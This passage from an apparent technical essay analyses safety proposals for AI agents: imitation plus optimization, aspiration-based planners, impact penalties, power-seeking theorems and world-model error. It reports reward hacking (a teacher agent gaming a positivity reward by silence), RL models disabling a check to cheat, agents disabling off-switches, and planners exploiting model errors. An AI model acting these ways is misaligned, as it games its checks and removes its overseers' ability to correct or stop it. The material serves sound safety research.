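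Cohen and colleagues' theorem makes the argument precise for an idealized imitator. The imitator considers every hypothesis about the demonstrators that a computer program can express. A hypothesis whose program is *n* bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter, simpler hypotheses start with more weight. The imitator updates these weights by Bayes' rule as it watches the demonstrators. The theorem concerns what happens after an event that has never occurred before, and the proof runs roughly as follows.

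1. Take any hypothesis about how the demonstrators behave. Construct a second one, under which they behave in exactly the same way until the new event and from then on pursue a nearly maximal reward.
2. The second program is longer by some number of bits, Δ. It needs these to describe the event, the reward and the switch. Its starting weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the first.
3. Until the event happens, both hypotheses make the same predictions, so no amount of past data can change the ratio of their weights.
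4. After the event, at least a share of about 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's forecast belongs to reward-seeking behaviour. An agent that adopts this behaviour diverges from the imitator by at most about Δ bits.

If the switch takes 100 extra bits to describe, the divergence is at most 69 nats, however long the agent then seeks reward and however safe the demonstrators were. More training data help only by leaving fewer simple events that haven't happened yet, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extraordinarily slowly. They compare it to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

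The theorem matters for safety if nearly maximal reward is dangerous, as it would be for an agent that could take control of its own reward. But the theorem is about an imitator that nobody can build, so experiments are needed to test whether real networks are equally unlikely to rule out simple behaviour.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested this with Mixtral, an open-weight language model released in 2023. An agent played the teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. A separate program rated how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as its reward. The agent's policy started from Mixtral's own predictions of what a teacher would say, and was designed so that it could depart from them by at most a fixed amount in total over the conversation, either 10 or 20 nats.

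The agents earned reward by staying silent rather than by encouraging the student, as a good teacher might have. When the teacher says nothing, the student usually says nothing too, and an empty reply counts as neutral, which is worth 0.5. Conversations were limited to 256 tokens (words or parts of words), so a rapid exchange of empty messages collected many such rewards. With 20 nats, the agent used a large part of its budget on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral itself gave further silence a high probability, so staying silent used almost none of the budget. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more empty replies. With 10 nats, it produced the pattern less reliably, though it used nearly all its budget trying.

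Another language model, GPT-3.5, then compared pairs of conversations and picked the better teacher.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral against the 10-nat agent | Mixtral, 85% | Mixtral, 71% |
| Mixtral against the 20-nat agent | Mixtral, 89% | Mixtral, 96% |
| 10-nat agent against the 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82% | 10-nat agent, 86% |

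A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing when a student writes that they "didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent diverged from real teachers by more than 10 nats while staying within 10 nats of the model of them. Empty messages didn't make up a smaller share of longer conversations, and under the 20-nat budget they made up a larger one, so designers should limit the total divergence rather than the divergence per token.

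The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows an optimizer turning an imitator towards simple, unhuman behaviour, in this case a teacher's silence, with only a small KL divergence from the imitator. It doesn't show that high-reward policies are generally simple, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to this reward. Nor does it show dangerous behaviour, since a silent teacher is merely rude. The experiment is also small, with three agents at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the researchers discarded because it had learned too little.

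Later work supports the distinction between imitating and optimizing. Khalifa and colleagues trained models on the puzzle data, which contained 1.2 per cent cheats, and the models hardly ever cheated. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the models for passing the check. Qwen2.5-7B ended up cheating on 96 per cent of puzzles, nearly always by disabling the check. Without the imitation stage, the same reward did not teach it to cheat. Llama 3.1-8B almost never cheated at any stage, so the outcome isn't inevitable. The imitator didn't have to invent the cheats, because they were already in the data, but the optimizer amplified a rare behaviour much as Cohen and colleagues predict.

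An imitator can also go wrong without an optimizer. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that in some tasks with continuous actions, such as steering angles, an imitator's error is small in training but grows exponentially with the number of steps once it acts. Each small mistake takes it further from the situations it learned about. This is the commenter's worry about the robot that strays close to a vase.

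### What conditioning costs in nats

Cohen and colleagues' agents maximized a reward, whereas a return-conditioned model with a fixed target doesn't search. Comparing their budgets with the KL divergence that conditioning produces shows how far their result applies. If a share *q* of any distribution *P* over episodes meets the target, conditioning makes each of those episodes 1/*q* times as likely and removes the rest. The KL divergence from *P* is therefore exactly ln(1/*q*) nats, which gives the robot's 0.9 nats.

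| Share of episodes that meet the target | Divergence in nats |
|---|---|
| 40% | 0.9 |
| 5% | 3.0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 |
| 1 in 22,000 | 10 |
| 1 in 485 million | 20 |

The robot's target of 10 uses less than a tenth of the smaller budget in the teacher experiment. Its owners would have to ask for an outcome that occurs in one run in 22,000 to use all of that budget.

Conditioning is also safer than an optimizer allowed the same divergence from the network. If the network gives a probability of one in 1,000 to some bizarre action that meets the target, conditioning with *q* = 0.4 raises this to one in 400. An optimizer that may diverge by the same 0.9 nats can take that action on about 21 per cent of runs. The teacher experiment is therefore weak evidence against conditioning on a common target, but much stronger evidence against drawing targets with exponential weights, because that method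 is equivalent to maximizing return with a KL penalty. The experiment is also relevant to a planner that uses divergence from a learned default policy as a criterion, although a planner with a moderate target gains less from exploiting the imitator's mistakes.

However, the *P* in this calculation is the network's model of the log, which may give probability to outcomes that never occur in the log. If the network gives the cellar a probability of 1 per cent, conditioning on a return of 10 raises this to 2.5 per cent. Because the cellar does ten times the damage of the flower bed, the robot's average damage almost doubles, from 0.25 to 0.49. The factor of 1/*q* still limits the increase, but it now multiplies the average harm under the network's model rather than the average harm in the log. A later section discusses a proposal by Cohen and colleagues for an imitator that asks for help when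 it is uncertain.

The amount of selection also adds up when designers keep raising the standard. If each round of training keeps the top 5 per cent of the previous round's episodes, every round adds 3 nats, and the total passes 10 in the fourth. Bad luck can also increase the selection needed within a single run. If only one in 100 recorded operators who met a shut gate still delivered the parcel, conditioning on delivery at that gate takes ln(100), or 4.6 nats, even though delivery is common overall.

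The penalty has no limit if the target never occurs in the log. For a return of 30, *q* is zero, so even a perfect model of the log does not define which actions to take, and the log does not determine what a real network does when given that target.

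## Whether safety criteria pick out safe behaviour

An aspiration-based planner predicts the results of actions instead of copying actions from logs, so it can pursue targets that no log contains. It relies on its criteria to separate safe ways of reaching a target from unsafe ones. Heitzig and his team have proposed several criteria, and most are simple enough to check by hand.

### A steady total

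Owners usually want the robot to bring back about the same amount every time, so variance is the obvious first criterion:

variance = E[total²] − (E[total])²,

where E stands for the average over all the ways an episode can go. The planner already fixes the average total, so lowering the variance means lowering the average of the squared total. Dima and colleagues compute this backwards from the end of the episode. If an action brings a reward *r* now and a total *W* afterwards, then

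(*r* + *W*)² = *r*² + 2*rW* + *W*²,

so the planner only needs the averages of *W* and *W*² for each situation that may follow.

This calculation gives the variance of an existing plan. Finding the plan with the lowest variance is much harder. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2011) proves that the problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for every case would also solve many other problems that have no known fast solution. The proof uses an agent whose episode ends immediately half the time, with a total of zero. Otherwise, the agent passes a series of stops, each with a number that it must add to its total or subtract from it. The variance is zero only if the total is always zero. Zero variance therefore requires the agent to split the numbers into two groups with equal sums. This is easy for 3, 5 and 8, but 30 numbers allow about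 a billion combinations of plus and minus. The same proof shows that it is also NP-hard to find a plan that has an exact average and keeps the variance below a limit.

The result concerns the worst case. If all rewards are whole numbers, the planner can add the running total to its description of each situation and solve the problem by linear programming. In an episode of 100 steps with rewards between −10 and 10, this multiplies the number of situations by up to 2,001. *Mean-Variance Optimization of Discrete Time Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Xia, 2017) found that fixing the mean turns the search into an ordinary planning problem in tasks that never end and where later rewards count for less. For tasks of fixed length, *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) reported that an efficient method was still missing and proposed one.

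The running total also matters because an agent can use it to offset earlier chance outcomes. In an example from Mannor and Tsitsiklis, the agent first receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses to receive 0 or 1. An agent that remembers the first amount can choose the other and always end with a total of 1. The planner can't do this, because with a target of 1 its rescaling rule sets an aspiration of ½ for the second step whatever happened at the first. It therefore chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability, and ends with a total of 0 a quarter of the time and 2 another quarter. A variance criterion can't reduce this variation, because the aspiration leaves it no choice at the second step.

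Mannor and Tsitsiklis point out that an agent that does compensate may seek losses after unexpectedly large early rewards, to keep the variance small. For example, a parcel robot with a target return of 10 that had collected 12 by noon would look for a way to lose 2.

Heitzig also offers a cheap substitute that looks only one step ahead. Write *e* for the total that the planner still wants from its situation *s*, and *e*ₐ for the aspiration it gives to action *a*. The criterion is

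closeness = (*e*ₐ − *e*)² / (high(*s*) − low(*s*))²,

where low and high are the ends of the feasible range and smaller values are better. If the planner mixes two actions with aspirations far from *e*, the total must vary, and a low score avoids this. But the criterion ignores any variation that comes after the action. On the apple-shopping trip, the bus has an aspiration of exactly 2.5, so it scores a perfect 0, while walking and staying at home both score worse. Yet the variance is 4.25 by bus and 1.25 for the plan that mixes walking with staying at home. The substitute prefers the less steady plan.

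### Fourteen apples in a week

The next two criteria are meant to keep the agent moderate. An agent whose aspiration lies at the very end of an action's range will have to maximize or minimize from then on, so Heitzig penalizes aspirations near the ends:

extremity of aspiration = 4 × [ (*e*ₐ − low(*a*)) / (high(*a*) − low(*a*)) − ½ ]².

The score is 0 in the middle of the range and 1 at either end. The other criterion applies the same idea to the action itself. If δₐ is the expected immediate reward of action *a*, and δmin and δmax are the lowest and highest that any action offers, then

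extremity of action = 4 × [ (δₐ − δmin) / (δmax − δmin) − ½ ]².

Heitzig tests both on an agent that has to come home with 14 apples after seven days. Each day it can harvest up to six apples or eat up to six. Closeness gives no guidance on the first day, because all 13 possible actions keep 14 apples within reach and score 0.

Suppose the agent minimizes the extremity of its aspiration. If it harvests *a* apples on the first day, the six remaining days can bring the total to anything between *a* − 36 and *a* + 36. The middle of that range is *a*, and the possible value closest to 14 is 6, so it harvests 6. It now needs 8, and the same reasoning gives 6 again. On the third day it needs 2, harvests 2, and, as Heitzig remarks, spends the rest of the week lying in the grass.

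An agent that minimizes the extremity of its action does the reverse. Harvesting nothing is halfway between eating six apples and harvesting six, so the agent does nothing for as long as it can. After four idle days, three days remain, in which it can harvest at most 18 apples. If it waited another day, it could harvest only 12, so it harvests two on the fifth day and six on each of the last two.

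Heitzig then adds the two criteria together and reports that the agent still harvests six apples first, followed by four, two and one. This calculation adds squared numbers of apples, so the penalty is (14 − 6)² + 6² = 100 for harvesting six and 106 for harvesting five. However, the formulas above divide each distance by a range. With that scaling, the first-day penalty is (8/36)² + (6/6)² = 1.05 for harvesting six and (14/36)² = 0.15 for harvesting nothing, so the agent starts by waiting.

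| What the agent minimizes | Apples harvested each day | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| Extremity of aspiration | 6, 6, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 76 |
| Extremity of action | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 6, 6 | 76 |
| Sum of both, in apples | 6, 4, 2, 1, then one more | 58 |
| Sum of both, scaled as defined | 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 4, 5 | 48 |
| Sum of squares over the whole week | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 28 |

The obvious moderate plan is to harvest two apples a day, but none of the one-step criteria selects it. The first criterion accounts for how a large harvest affects the agent's later position, but not for how extreme the harvest itself is. The second accounts for today's harvest, but not for what waiting will force the agent to do on Saturday and Sunday. Adding the two helps somewhat, but whether the agent harvests too early or too late then depends on a choice of units that wasn't made with safety in mind.

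### Criteria that look further ahead

Heitzig blames the failures on the criteria being shortsighted. A farsighted criterion, like the one in the last row of the table, adds up a penalty over the rest of the episode, and the planner can compute it backwards from the end. But the total depends on what the agent will do later, so the planner has to work out the agent's later policy before it can score the present action.

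The most developed farsighted proposal avoids this dependence. *Disordering potential* measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it tried, or if something inside it broke. Dima and colleagues present it as a kind of fail-safe, loosely related to limiting power. They imagine a policy that causes as much disorder as possible, and measure the result by its entropy, a standard measure of unpredictability:

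*H*(*s*) = ln Σ exp( *H*(*s*, *a*) ),

*H*(*s*, *a*) = E[ −ln P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) + *H*(*s*′) ].

The sum in the first line runs over the available actions, the average in the second runs over the situations *s*′ that may follow, and *H* is zero at the end of the episode. If each action has only one possible outcome, *H* is the logarithm of the number of action sequences the agent can still take. A robot in an empty corridor with one way forward scores 0, and a robot at a panel with 1,000 settings scores ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats.

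The measure counts futures regardless of how bad they are. A room with 1,000 shades of paint scores 6.9, and a room with a single button that floods the town scores ln 2, or 0.7. The recursion also counts two buttons as separate options when they do the same thing, although the second makes the future no less predictable. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) similarly criticises *empowerment*, a measure of how much an agent's actions can determine what it later observes, as inappropriately sensitive to how designers encode the actions. Heitzig lists empowerment among the promising measures of an agent's power.

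In the apple example, disordering potential has no effect because the agent starts with 13⁷ possible weeks, or 18 nats, and loses ln 13 each day whatever it harvests. Heitzig's other farsighted proposal, the expected distance between the final situation and the initial one, doesn't help either if distance is measured by the number of apples at home, because every successful plan ends 14 apples from where it started. Looking further ahead makes a criterion less shortsighted, but the criterion still has to measure something the owners care about.

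### Impact measures in small worlds

Researchers have tested *impact measures* much more than other families of criteria. An impact measure penalizes the agent for the difference between the present state of the world and a *baseline*, such as the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. In these tests, an ordinary maximizer has the penalty subtracted from its reward, but a planner could use the same measure as a criterion for choosing among policies.

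Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, start from a simple measure, which asks whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. Its weakness is that breaking one vase earns the same maximum penalty as breaking a hundred. They replace it with *relative reachability*,

penalty = (1/|S|) Σ max( R(baseline; *s*) − R(now; *s*), 0 ),

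where R(*x*; *s*) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how easily the agent can get from *x* to state *s*. The penalty is the average loss of access over all |S| states. In one test, the agent has to push a box out of its way. The simple measure penalizes every push equally, so the agent takes the shortest path and wedges the box in a corner. Relative reachability penalizes that push more, because it rules out every state in which the box is somewhere else.

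The new measure is less sensitive to size than this suggests. Suppose a room holds 100 vases, and ignore how long it takes to get from one state to another. The first broken vase rules out half of all combinations of whole and broken vases. The second rules out another quarter, and the tenth about a thousandth. The measure therefore penalises breaking all 100 only about twice as much as breaking one.

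The choice of baseline can also make an agent interfere needlessly. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, a conveyor belt carries a plate of sushi to a hungry customer. An agent that compares the world with its starting state takes the sushi off the belt, because the customer can't undo eating it. Heitzig's distance between the final and initial situations uses the same baseline, so it could encourage the same interference.

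Comparing the world with what would have happened if the agent had never acted solves this problem but creates another. An agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from the end of a belt collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step, and then simulating what follows. They call avoiding such problems a bare minimum and don't claim to have solved the problem of side effects.

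*Attainable utility preservation*, the method of Turner and colleagues, replaces access to states with the ability to pursue goals. The designers supply a set of extra reward functions. Let *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) be the most that the agent could still collect of the *i*-th one after taking action *a*. The penalty is

Σ | *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, nothing) |,

which the designers divide by the total the agent could collect after doing nothing, and then weight by a number λ. The extra rewards can be random. If the agent remains about as able to pursue many arbitrary goals as before, it has probably also kept its ability to pursue the right one. Gains count as well as losses, because an agent that hides from the people who want to switch it off gains ability.

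Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grids, using 30 random reward functions. The agent could wedge a crate in a corner, bump into a person, block a pallet, put a rescued vase back on its belt, or disable its off-switch. Nobody told it that these were side effects. Five random reward functions were enough to prevent a side effect, which supports the idea that the abilities to reach different goals are correlated. With λ above 1, however, the agent never finished its task, because reaching the goal ended the episode and removed every other opportunity.

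The version that learns without a world model failed the off-switch test. With the discount factor used, an agent that disables the switch can expect 250 units of a reward for staying on. An agent that does nothing for one step can expect 249, because it can still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty for disabling it now is therefore 1 instead of 250. Agents that plan with a world model have an advantage here, because they can simulate doing nothing until the shutdown happens, which makes the penalty large.

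*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes, however, that attainable utility preservation protects the agent's own options. A robot that tramples a flower bed ruins a summer of the gardener's work, but this hardly changes what the robot can do afterwards.

### Tests on language-model agents

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted the penalty for agents built on language models. They replace the attainable rewards with scores from several "overseers", which are weaker models that each judge a proposed action on one point, such as honesty or fairness. The penalty is the sum of the differences between an action's scores and those of a cautious default action. The agent takes the action with the highest value of

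usefulness − λ × penalty,

and the program raises λ after each violation and lowers it after good behaviour, so that the long-run rate of violations approaches a level the owners choose.

They ran it on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventures in which players can get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting people. These are averages over ten runs of one game, each 100 steps long.

| Setting | Ethical violations | Reward in the game |
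|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Chosen level of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Chosen level of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Chosen level of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the safest action | 0% | 35.0 |

The loosest setting removed about two-fifths of the violations without visibly reducing reward, but stricter settings reduced reward considerably. In a second experiment, on software tasks, the rate of harmful choices also stayed close to the chosen level.

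This is the best evidence so far that an impact penalty can work outside small grids, but it barely tests Heitzig's hypothesis that useful criteria need not refer to human values. The overseers judged harm and honesty directly, the default was the action with the fewest violations, and the program could observe each violation after it happened. The method needs a default known to be safe. Overman and Bayati add that it is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes, because it controls a long-run rate.

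Other work on language-model agents comes closer to a generic criterion. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes a guard that blocks hard-to-reverse actions. The paper also notes that researchers have mostly considered risky actions when evaluating such agents, rather than when training them.

### Minimizing a criterion is still optimizing

A planner that strictly minimizes a criterion gives up much of the freedom the target left it. Expected damage, for example, is linear like expected return, so minimizing it leaves only a face, edge or corner of the set of successful policies. For the parcel robot with an average target of 10, this reduces the four free dimensions to two. Some freedom remains because several routes do no damage, which is the minimum possible. A criterion without such ties would leave a single policy, as maximization usually does.

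Whether strict minimization is dangerous depends on what the agent can do to lower its score. If the score measures damage, a robot that does none can't lower it further. But a robot that minimizes disordering potential could lower its score by smashing the control panel with 1,000 settings. The agent that rescued the vase and then put it back on the belt did break it to score well on a safety measure. I therefore think strict minimization brings back the original problem for any criterion on which drastic actions can improve the score.

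Heitzig's team prefers a softmin choice for this reason, and also suggests limiting how far a good score on one criterion can make up for a bad score on another. If each criterion *L*ᵢ runs from 0 to 1 and the weights *b*ᵢ add up to 1, the combined penalty is

*L* = 1 − [ Σ *b*ᵢ (1 − *L*ᵢ)^ρ ]^(1/ρ).

With ρ = 1, *L* is a weighted average of the scores. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, *L* approaches the worst score. If one action scores 0.1 and 0.9 and another scores 0.5 and 0.5, both average 0.5 with equal weights, but ρ = −1 gives 0.82 for the first and 0.5 for the second.

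Designers also have to decide how random the choice should be. Heitzig suggests fixing the odds between the most and the least likely action, by setting

β = η / (highest penalty − lowest penalty).

With η = 3, the odds of choosing the lowest-impact option over the highest-impact one are always 20 to 1, so adding a far worse option makes the robot choose the other harmful options more often. With the earlier impacts of 0.2 for the paved path and 1.0 for the flower bed, and no other routes, the robot crosses the flower bed on 5 per cent of its runs. Adding the cellar, with an impact of 10, widens the range and lowers β from 3.75 to 0.31, and the robot then crosses the flower bed on 43 per cent of its runs. It also goes through the cellar on 2.7 per cent, which makes it 94 per cent likely to wreck the cellar at least once in 100 runs. Designers should remove options like the cellar with a filter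 or a hard limit before they apply this rule.

Choosing at random carries a small chance of a bad action on every run. That risk is acceptable when the worst remaining action would be to trample a flower bed, but not when a single bad action would be a disaster.

### Power and modest goals

A deeper objection is that a modest target may still reward an agent for gaining power. Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, begin with the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him, and if he goes right, he can reach either a cherry or an apple. Suppose an agent values death at 10 and the two fruits at 5 and 0. Swapping the value of death with that of either fruit gives a goal for which survival is better. Every goal that favours death can be rearranged in at least two ways to favour staying alive.

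Their theorem extends this beyond maximizers. A decision rule is *retargetable* if, whenever a goal leads it to pick an outcome from a small set A, designers can rearrange that goal in *n* different ways that each lead it to pick from a larger set B. Different starting goals must never produce the same rearranged goal. Then, among all rearrangements of any goal, at least *n* times as many lead to B as to A. Staying active and keeping options open usually gives access to more outcomes, so most goals lead to that behaviour.

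The theorem also applies to agents with a target return. An agent that has to end with exactly 10 must reach the outcome worth 10. In four of the six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to the outcomes, this requires Pac-Man to stay alive, which is the same proportion as for a maximizer.

Heitzig replies that such counting arguments seem to assume a randomly picked policy. This misreads the theorem, which counts over goals and allows the agent to choose deliberately for each one. But the reply contains a better point, because a strong criterion against gaining power makes a planner partly "stubborn". Turner and Tadepalli's example of a stubborn rule is one that picks the same outcome whatever the goal. The theorem doesn't apply to that rule, and they list decision rules that aren't retargetable among the cases their results don't cover.

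How much this helps depends on the target. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and the agent lets people switch it off in one of them. Suppose also that three of the ten meet the target on every run, and consider every way of choosing those three.

| Planner | Accepts being switched off |
|---|---|
| Picks at random among successful outcomes | for 10% of goals, on average |
| Always accepts if the target allows it | for 30% of goals |
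| The same, when nine of ten outcomes meet the target | for 90% of goals |

Deliberate selection triples the share. For the other 70 per cent of goals, every successful outcome requires the agent to stay on, so no criterion can help. Heitzig's reply is therefore weak for demanding targets, though it is sound for easy ones.

The theorem is limited because it gives equal weight to every rearrangement of a goal, whereas people rarely choose goals at random. Staying alive in Pac-Man is also very different from taking control of anything. Thorstad argues in *What power seeking theorems do not show* that theorems of this kind don't establish the claim needed to predict catastrophe, which is that agents with many different goals would seek enough power to disempower humanity. The theorem gives designers a reason to check for incentives to seek power, but it doesn't show how strong those incentives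 are.

The meaning of "reach" also affects whether a modest goal puts an agent in conflict with people who might switch it off, as in the forum commenter's paperclip example. Suppose the parcel robot's owners switch it off at the start of 30 per cent of its runs, and it can collect up to 20 on the others. It can still average 10 by collecting about 14.3 whenever they leave it on. It can reach any average up to 14 without resisting, but to average 15 it would have to interfere with the switch.

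At a target of 10, the choice depends on the criteria, which favour different policies. If the robot leaves the switch alone, its total is 0 or 14.3, with a variance of 43. If it disables the switch, it can collect exactly 10 every time, with a variance of 0. The variance criterion therefore favours disabling the switch. Disordering potential favours leaving it alone. If a robot that is sure to stay on has a potential of 20 nats, one that may be switched off has about 14.6. Whether the robot lets its owners switch it off therefore depends on how its designers weighted steady deliveries against limiting what it could do.

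## Whether the world model is accurate enough

Good criteria help only if the world model predicts the harm they penalize. The interval theorem assumes that every probability in the model is correct, which is reasonable for a board game but not for a garden. A learned model is slightly wrong almost everywhere, and these errors can add up over an episode.

### How a small error grows

The *total variation* between a model and the real world is the largest difference between any event's probability in the model and its probability in the world. Suppose the total variation for the next situation is at most ε, whatever the current situation and action. An episode has *H* steps, each with a known reward between 0 and 1. The standard argument compares the same policy in the model and in the world.

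1. Start both in the same situation and let them share their random draws, so that they agree as often as possible. At each step, they separate with a probability of at most ε.
2. After *t* steps, the probability that they have separated is at most *t*ε.
3. Until they separate, both give the same reward. Afterwards, the rewards differ by at most 1. The expected rewards after *t* steps therefore differ by at most *t*ε.
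4. Adding these differences from *t* = 0 to *t* = *H* − 1 gives ε*H*(*H* − 1)/2, or about ε*H*²/2.

With 100 steps and ε = 0.001, the predicted and true expected returns can differ by 0.001 × 4,950, or about 5 out of a possible 100. If a planner chooses a policy with a predicted average return between 48 and 52, the true average could be anywhere from about 43 to 57. With 1,000 steps, the difference can reach about 500 out of a possible 1,000.

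Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, improve on this by noting that the model and the world can't separate twice. They are still together after *t* steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ᵗ, which lowers the limit to

*H* − (1 − (1 − ε)^*H*) / ε.

For 100 steps this limit is 4.8 instead of 5, and for 1,000 steps it is 368 instead of 500. No smaller limit holds in general, because the error reaches this one when the model predicts a reward of 1 at every step but the real world has a chance of ε per step of entering a state that gives no reward and can't be left.

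The bound requires the model's error to be at most ε in every situation. Developers usually measure the average error on recorded situations, but a planner may reach situations that weren't recorded. The ε that applies to its plans can therefore be much larger than the measured error.

### A danger the model leaves out

Suppose that every step carries a 0.001 chance of an accident, but the world model contains no accidents. The predicted probability of an accident is zero, while the true probability over 100 steps is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5 per cent. If the owners had set a limit of 5 per cent, the planner would accept the task even though the risk exceeds that limit. The same small error per step can therefore matter more for accidents than for the return, where owners might tolerate being 5 points off.

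A lemma in *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) shows that this is nearly the worst case. An error of ε per step can change the probability of any outcome after *H* steps by at most *H*ε, which is 10 percentage points here. To predict the chance of an accident over 100 steps to within one percentage point, designers would need an ε of about 0.0001. That takes a lot of data, since even a danger with a probability of 0.001 per step has a 5 per cent chance of never appearing in 3,000 recorded steps.

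Some models leave out dangers by design. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, points out that a model may contain enough information to do a task but not enough to do it safely. MuZero, a game-playing system, learns a model that predicts only what its search uses, such as rewards and good moves. Damage doesn't affect the parcel robot's return, so nothing in this kind of training would lead the robot's model to represent what is in the cellar. Models that generate video have a different weakness, because their predictions can look realistic and still be physically wrong.

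### Why selection makes the error worse

The error bound applies to any policy, but a planner favours policies with a low predicted penalty. Some of these predictions are low only because the model underestimates the penalty.

Suppose 100 routes all have a true impact of 1, and the model's predictions are right on average, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 0.3. The lowest predicted impact will typically be about 0.25. The owners would see a plan whose predicted impact is about a quarter of its true impact, even though the model has no overall bias. Adding more routes widens the gap.

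One bad prediction can greatly increase the damage the parcel robot does. The earlier softmin example left out the cellar, Route D, and used predicted impacts of 0.2 for the paved path and 1.0 for the flower bed. If the cellar is added, the model gives it a predicted impact of 0 because the training data included no cellar runs, but the real damage is 10. With β = 3, the weights for the path, flower bed and cellar are 0.549, 0.050 and 1, so the robot goes through the cellar on 1 / 1.599, or about 63 per cent, of its runs. Average damage rises from about 0.08 to about 6.3.

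| How the planner chooses | Runs through the cellar | Average damage |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the penalty (β = 0) | 33% | 3.7 |
| Softmin with β = 3 | 63% | 6.3 |
| Softmin with β = 10 | 88% | 8.8 |
| Strict minimization | 100% | 10 |

A larger β makes the robot safer when the predictions are right, but this kind of error reverses the effect. If the model had predicted the true impact of 10, a robot with β = 3 would take the cellar about once in six trillion runs.

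Data-based selection never picks the cellar if the network has learned the log exactly. If the network wrongly gives the cellar some probability, conditioning multiplies that probability by at most 1/*q*, or 2.5 here. There is no such limit on how much one wrong number can change the planner's behaviour.

### Whether a target return helps

A target does remove one reason to exploit errors. Suppose the model instead predicts a return of 30 for the cellar, when the real return is 10. A maximizer would always go through the cellar. A planner with a target of 10 gains nothing from a high predicted return. If it pairs the cellar with the paved path, it never takes the cellar. If it pairs the cellar with giving up early, it takes the cellar on (10 − 5) / (30 − 5), or a fifth, of its runs. The robot's actual average return would then be 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6, which is below its target, but it would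 do far less damage than the maximizer.

The error bound also applies differently to the two kinds of agent. Lobel and Parr show that a policy that is optimal in the model can fall short of the best policy in reality by twice the bound, because the model may overestimate the return of the first and underestimate the return of the second. For an agent with a target, only the error in its own plan matters, so the bound applies once.

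This advantage doesn't extend to the penalties. In the example with a predicted impact of 0, the cellar's predicted return was exactly right, so the target didn't keep the robot out. The planner still searched for a low penalty, and found one that the model had underestimated. The return also has a smaller problem. The planner computes each feasible range by maximizing and minimizing within the model, so the ends of the range, which it uses to set later aspirations, are likely to be too far apart.

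A moderate target therefore protects the planner from overestimated returns, but not from underestimates of the harm that the planner's criteria are mainly meant to prevent.

### Planners that exploit learned models

By 2019, researchers had seen planners exploit the errors of learned models. The problem is especially serious in *offline* reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed log and can't try out new actions. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) reports that learning a world model from the log and then directly optimizing a policy inside it often makes the policy substantially worse. In 2020, the methods MOPO and MOReL made the agent pessimistic about situations the log doesn't cover, and variations are still in use.

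In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured how often current planners exploit current world models. They used three publicly released models that predict how a camera image will change, using the compressed form of the image that an image-recognition network produces. The planner has a picture of the goal. It samples 300 sequences of actions, keeps the 30 whose predicted results are closest to the goal, samples new sequences similar to those, and repeats this for 30 rounds. Tian and colleagues ran the resulting plan in a simulator after every round.

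In a task called Wall, an agent has to get through a door between two rooms. On 148 such problems, success rose to 56 per cent after 11 rounds, then fell to 39 per cent after 30 rounds and 28 per cent after 60. Throughout, the model predicted that the plans were improving. After 10 rounds, 85 per cent of a predicted difference between two candidate plans was real, but after 20 rounds only 44 per cent was, so by then the planner was choosing plans mostly on the basis of the model's errors.

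Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on between 14 and 68 per cent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8 per cent. The model's own predictions were little help in spotting the bad plans. On Wall, the predicted distance to the goal was about as good as chance at separating plans that worked from plans that had stopped working.

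These experiments measure failure to reach a goal, not harm, but they are still relevant to a planner with safety criteria because minimizing predicted distance and minimizing predicted impact are the same kind of search. Stopping the search at its best round, which is the closest these experiments come to accepting a good-enough plan, recovers part of the lost performance. Nobody appears to have run the same test on an aspiration-based planner.

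| Change on the Wall task | Success of the final plan |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| Keep actions within the recorded range | 52% |
| Stop at the best round | 56% |
| Penalize disagreement among five models | 61% |
| Add a "round-trip check" | 76% |
| Correct the training labels and retrain | 82% |

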